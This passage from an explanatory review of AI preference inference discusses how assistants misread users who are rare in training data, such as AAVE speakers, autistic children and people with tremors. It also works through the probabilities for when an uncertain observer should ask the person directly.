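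The calculation about asking applies only loosely here, because such assistants don't usually assign explicit probabilities to a user's possible goals, and users can say what they want. But Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on single answers discourages clarifying questions, so an assistant may still ask too few, for a different reason.

In any of these systems, the risk is greatest for people who are rare or missing in the training data. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their combined behaviour and the range of real behaviour. The clearest evidence about a particular group comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who found a larger gap between simulated and real customers for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Culture also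 affects the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a network trained on one group's judgements learns that group's idea of what counts as a mistake.

Part of the argument about people with disabilities is a prediction. Hong and colleagues mention that a person who is unfamiliar with the controls of a robot arm can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. A tremor or a slow hand could plausibly have the same effect, and practice would not reduce the error for someone who relies on the arm every day. The review also describes an experiment in which children said which target they meant to hit with a toy gun, and the experimenter secretly altered the result. Afterwards, typically developing four-year-olds named their intended target, but autistic children named the one that had been hit.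 If that holds outside the experiment, an autistic child who is asked what they wanted could name what they got instead. The same review suggests that a machine that performs like an autistic child needs more work. Applying that standard would tune observers to typical people.

Young children pose a similar difficulty because many don't yet understand false beliefs. A three-year-old who hides a toy in full view of the person who has to find it may not realise that the person knows where it is. A system that assumes the child has an adult's understanding could infer that the child wants the toy found.

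### The case for imperfect inference

A value learner can be useful without understanding people perfectly. The Minecraft assistant was wrong about many blocks, and people still found it helpful. Its advantage came from staying uncertain about the plan and treating a broken block as strong evidence that the player didn't want it. The shopping assistant has the same kind of evidence but misuses it. If it treated an accepted default as weak evidence and a change to B as strong evidence, it would conclude from the same 20 choices that the person prefers B.

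The observer can also allow for the possibility that its model is wrong. Suppose it starts with a 2% probability that neither of its types fits the person, in which case the choices are like coin tosses and give no evidence of preference. After 12 choices of A and 8 of B, that probability has risen to 93%. Acting now has an expected loss of about 4.7, so the observer asks instead.

This reserve of doubt fails for a person who accepts the default nine times in ten. After 18 choices of A and 2 of B, the 2% has shrunk to about 1 in 38,000, because the record fits "prefers A" so well. Occasional questions would still reach this person. Asking one every 50 orders adds a loss of 0.002 per order, and if a wrong order is a loss of 10, the questions are worth asking when the system misreads more than one person in 5,000. The system would also have to let the answer outweigh the odds it inferred from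 the person's choices.
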